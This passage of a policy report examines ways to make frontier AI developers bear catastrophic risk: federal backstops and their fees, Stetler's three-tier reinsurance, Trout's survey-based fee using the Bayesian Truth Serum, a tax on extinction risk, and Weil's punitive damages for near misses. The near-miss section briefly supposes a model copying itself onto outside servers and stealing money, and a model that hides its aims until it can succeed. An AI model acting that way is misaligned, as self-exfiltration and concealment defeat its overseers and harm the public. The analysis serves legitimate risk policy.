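| No cap, with a fee that reflects half of the improvement | $50 million | $512.5 million |
| No cap, with a fee that reflects all of the improvement | $75 million | $1 billion |
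| *Gain to society* | *$75 million* | *$1 billion* |

The free backstop gives the developer the least incentive to take care in both columns. The cap restores the developer's incentive to avoid the larger disaster, which would still bankrupt it, but leaves $170 billion of that harm unpaid. A backstop with a fee can encourage more care than no backstop, and in the $200 billion case it does so if the fee reflects more than about 8% of the improvement. Like very large private cover, a backstop with such a fee would have to be compulsory, because the fee would far exceed the developer's own expected loss.

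A rescue that is likely but not certain has a smaller effect. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will step in without having promised to, its gain in the larger disaster is $62.5 million, halfway between its gain with no backstop and its gain with a free one. So a government that has neither offered nor mentioned a backstop may already be weakening care, without collecting a fee.

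### How existing backstops charge

The American terrorism insurance program charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers money at essentially flat rates after an attack. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) cites a 2011 comparison with similar schemes in other developed countries that found signs of moral hazard among the insurers the American program protects. The government did charge nuclear plants for the indemnity it once provided under Price-Anderson, but it set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout points out that the fee could therefore affect only how large a plant the owner chose to build. The government later phased out the indemnity and made the industry share more of the risk.

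Both programs persuaded private insurers to sell more cover, which was one of their aims. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism so quickly that airlines were grounded and large construction projects halted, because lenders required insurance that nobody was selling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct loss of life and property in those attacks at about $56 billion and the total economic cost at about $150 billion, in 2026 dollars. A government might reasonably accept some moral hazard to prevent similar shutdowns after an AI disaster.

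Charging for risk is harder. The National Flood Insurance Program tries to, and has had persistent trouble with its prices and finances. *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*, from the American environmental group NRDC, describes a proposed federal reinsurer called "US Re" that would cover the worst natural disasters. US Re would benefit from the government's ability to borrow cheaply, and its designers want to pass on that saving while keeping prices in line with risk.

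In return for an AI backstop, the government could require more than payment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests requiring developers to meet security standards and disclose more about their models. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. No private evaluator could produce these scores, and they would help insurers set premiums that reflect the actual danger.

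### Stetler's three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a scheme in which frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare extreme ones. The proposal draws on insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods, and medical malpractice. Developers would have to meet eligibility conditions, which the government could change as the technology changed. Stetler prefers this to licensing, which requires a regulator to predict which models will be dangerous.

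The middle tier, Stetler's pool, would cover routine losses, whereas nuclear reactor owners pay together only after a disaster has used up the primary insurance. Ordinary insurers price routine losses best, and a developer that shared them equally with four rivals would keep only a fifth of what it saved by preventing its own losses. A pool for losses between the private limit and the federal layer would add money where the least is available.

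*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages. Leung and colleagues judge that a government backstop could cover larger losses than any private design but has the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet hit many insured companies at once. Congress created the terrorism program after an attack, and if it waits for a disaster before creating an AI program, it will be negotiating fees with an industry that already needs rescuing.

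### A fee set by a survey of experts

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a program in which the government insures developers with no insurer in between, so that the fee directly affects the company that creates the risk. Every developer would have to join if it trained a model above a set threshold of effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. If the government estimated that a disaster would cost $50 billion and that a model of that size had a 0.2% chance of causing one, the fee would be $100 million.

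A government agency would estimate the cost of each disaster. The probability would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know most about their models but have the strongest reason to understate the danger. Nobody can check the answers against the truth, since the disaster may never happen, so Trout would score them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

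Each expert answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether a model of a certain size has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and 30 say yes. On average, those 30 predicted that 25% would say yes, and the other 70 predicted 12%.

The method takes the geometric mean of all 100 predictions, which is about 15% for yes and 84% for no. The score for an answer is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" scores log₂(30/15), or 1 point, and "no" scores log₂(70/84), or about −0.26. At $1,000 a point, each person who said yes would gain $1,000 and each person who said no would lose about $260. Everyone also receives a separate score for how close their prediction was to the actual split.

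The scoring favours honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. An expert who believes the answer is yes should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many will agree with her, and so expect "yes" to score best. This works only if she expects enough of the others to be honest.

A developer has a competing reason to lie. If its answer could lower a $100 million fee by 1%, lying would save it $1 million, far more than it could earn in points. Trout suggests raising the payments dramatically, or leaving out a developer's answers when the government calculates that developer's own fee. But under the second rule, its answers would affect only its rivals' fees, so it might exaggerate the danger instead. Trout also suggests making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

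The survey is also vulnerable to collusion. A group could agree to answer "no" while predicting that hardly anyone else would, which would make "no" look surprisingly common. Their predictions would score badly, but developers facing large fees could accept that. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

Another weakness is that the method depends on the experts not knowing one another's opinions. If they had just seen a poll of one another, they would all predict the result correctly, every answer would score close to zero, and they would earn nothing for answering honestly. Trout would bar participants from polling other experts shortly before the survey, but someone else could still publish a poll.

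Even a perfect survey would show only what experts sincerely believe, and they may all be wrong. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. A fee based on the answers would not fall if a developer improved its safeguards but used the same amount of compute, which is close to Trout's own complaint about nuclear fees. The survey would also have to cover safeguards, which most of the experts couldn't see.

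### Losses that nobody could pay or collect

Some harms that worry AI researchers would leave no one to compensate. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the most extreme of which is human extinction. Liability, insurance and government backstops work by moving money after a loss, so none of them can help once there are no courts, claimants or taxpayers. Trout notes that even a government is judgment-proof in this case. A developer's staff would also die, which gives them some reason to take care, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

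Financial penalties can still influence a developer if it has to pay them while people are alive to collect. Trout's fee meets this condition. For extinction risk, the fee would be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium, because it would never fund a claim.

Setting the tax is very hard. Suppose the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a low figure. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the tax would be $8 billion. At one in a billion, it would be $8 million. Experts who disagree by a factor of a thousand about an unprecedented event can't easily settle the question with evidence, so the tax could either stop frontier development or hardly affect it.

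Since the money isn't needed for claims, Trout would spend it on prevention. Developers would contribute to the safety research they found most useful, and the government would add to their contributions using a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $16 million, of which the government would supply $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that helps the whole industry, but a developer could cheat by posing as four contributors.

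### Punitive damages for near misses

In the 2024 paper, Trout summarises and criticises Weil's proposal for a different way to make developers pay before a catastrophe. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would extend them to cases where a developer causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe.

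His argument starts from the point, which is hard to dispute, that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster after which nobody could pay or collect. He then assumes that some smaller accidents come from the same failures that could cause the disaster. For example, a model might copy itself onto outside servers and steal $50 million before engineers stop it, where a more capable model would have escaped for good. He also assumes that a court can estimate how much catastrophic risk the developer was taking. Finally, the developer must be able to pay the award and must expect it early enough to be more careful.

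If all of this holds, the right award makes a developer's expected damages equal the expected loss it imposes on everyone else. Suppose a developer creates a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year, and has a 1% yearly chance of a near miss that reaches court. Punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would then cost it an expected $100 million a year.

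The size of the award depends on how often near misses happen. If the chance of one were 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which a developer with $20 billion couldn't pay. The judgment-proof problem that Weil set out to solve would therefore return whenever near misses were rare. They might be rare for the most worrying cases, since a model that hid its aims until it could succeed would cause no small accident first. A developer might also learn to prevent the visible accidents without reducing the risk of the disaster.

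Trout doubts that courts could estimate these probabilities consistently, and expects developers to see spending on good lawyers as a safer investment than spending on safety measures. He also thinks the plan may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example above is 200 to 1.

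Some states, including California and New York, generally don't let a company insure against its own punitive damages, because the insurer would then bear the punishment. The developer stays fully exposed to the award, so cover can't make it careless, but the insurer has no stake in the catastrophic risk. In the example, the insurer would expect to pay 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, and would price the policy accordingly. Insurers providing Weil's compulsory cover in these states would therefore scrutinize ordinary harms but not the risk behind the punitive award. A state that wanted insurers to price that risk would have to allow cover for punitive damages and rely on insurers to control the moral hazard.

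The plan could also discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins only by searching its own records. A developer that expected to pay a $10 billion award for such an incident would have a strong reason not to search. Courts could reduce the award for developers that reported their own incidents, but this would also weaken their incentive to prevent incidents.

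Trout argues that a fee paid in advance would cause less litigation and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. It would also apply to a developer that never had a near miss. Weil's approach has the advantage that a court would examine an actual accident, whereas the experts in Trout's survey would judge a model before its training began. Both approaches require an estimate of the chance of the catastrophe itself, and the developer would pay too little if that estimate were too low.
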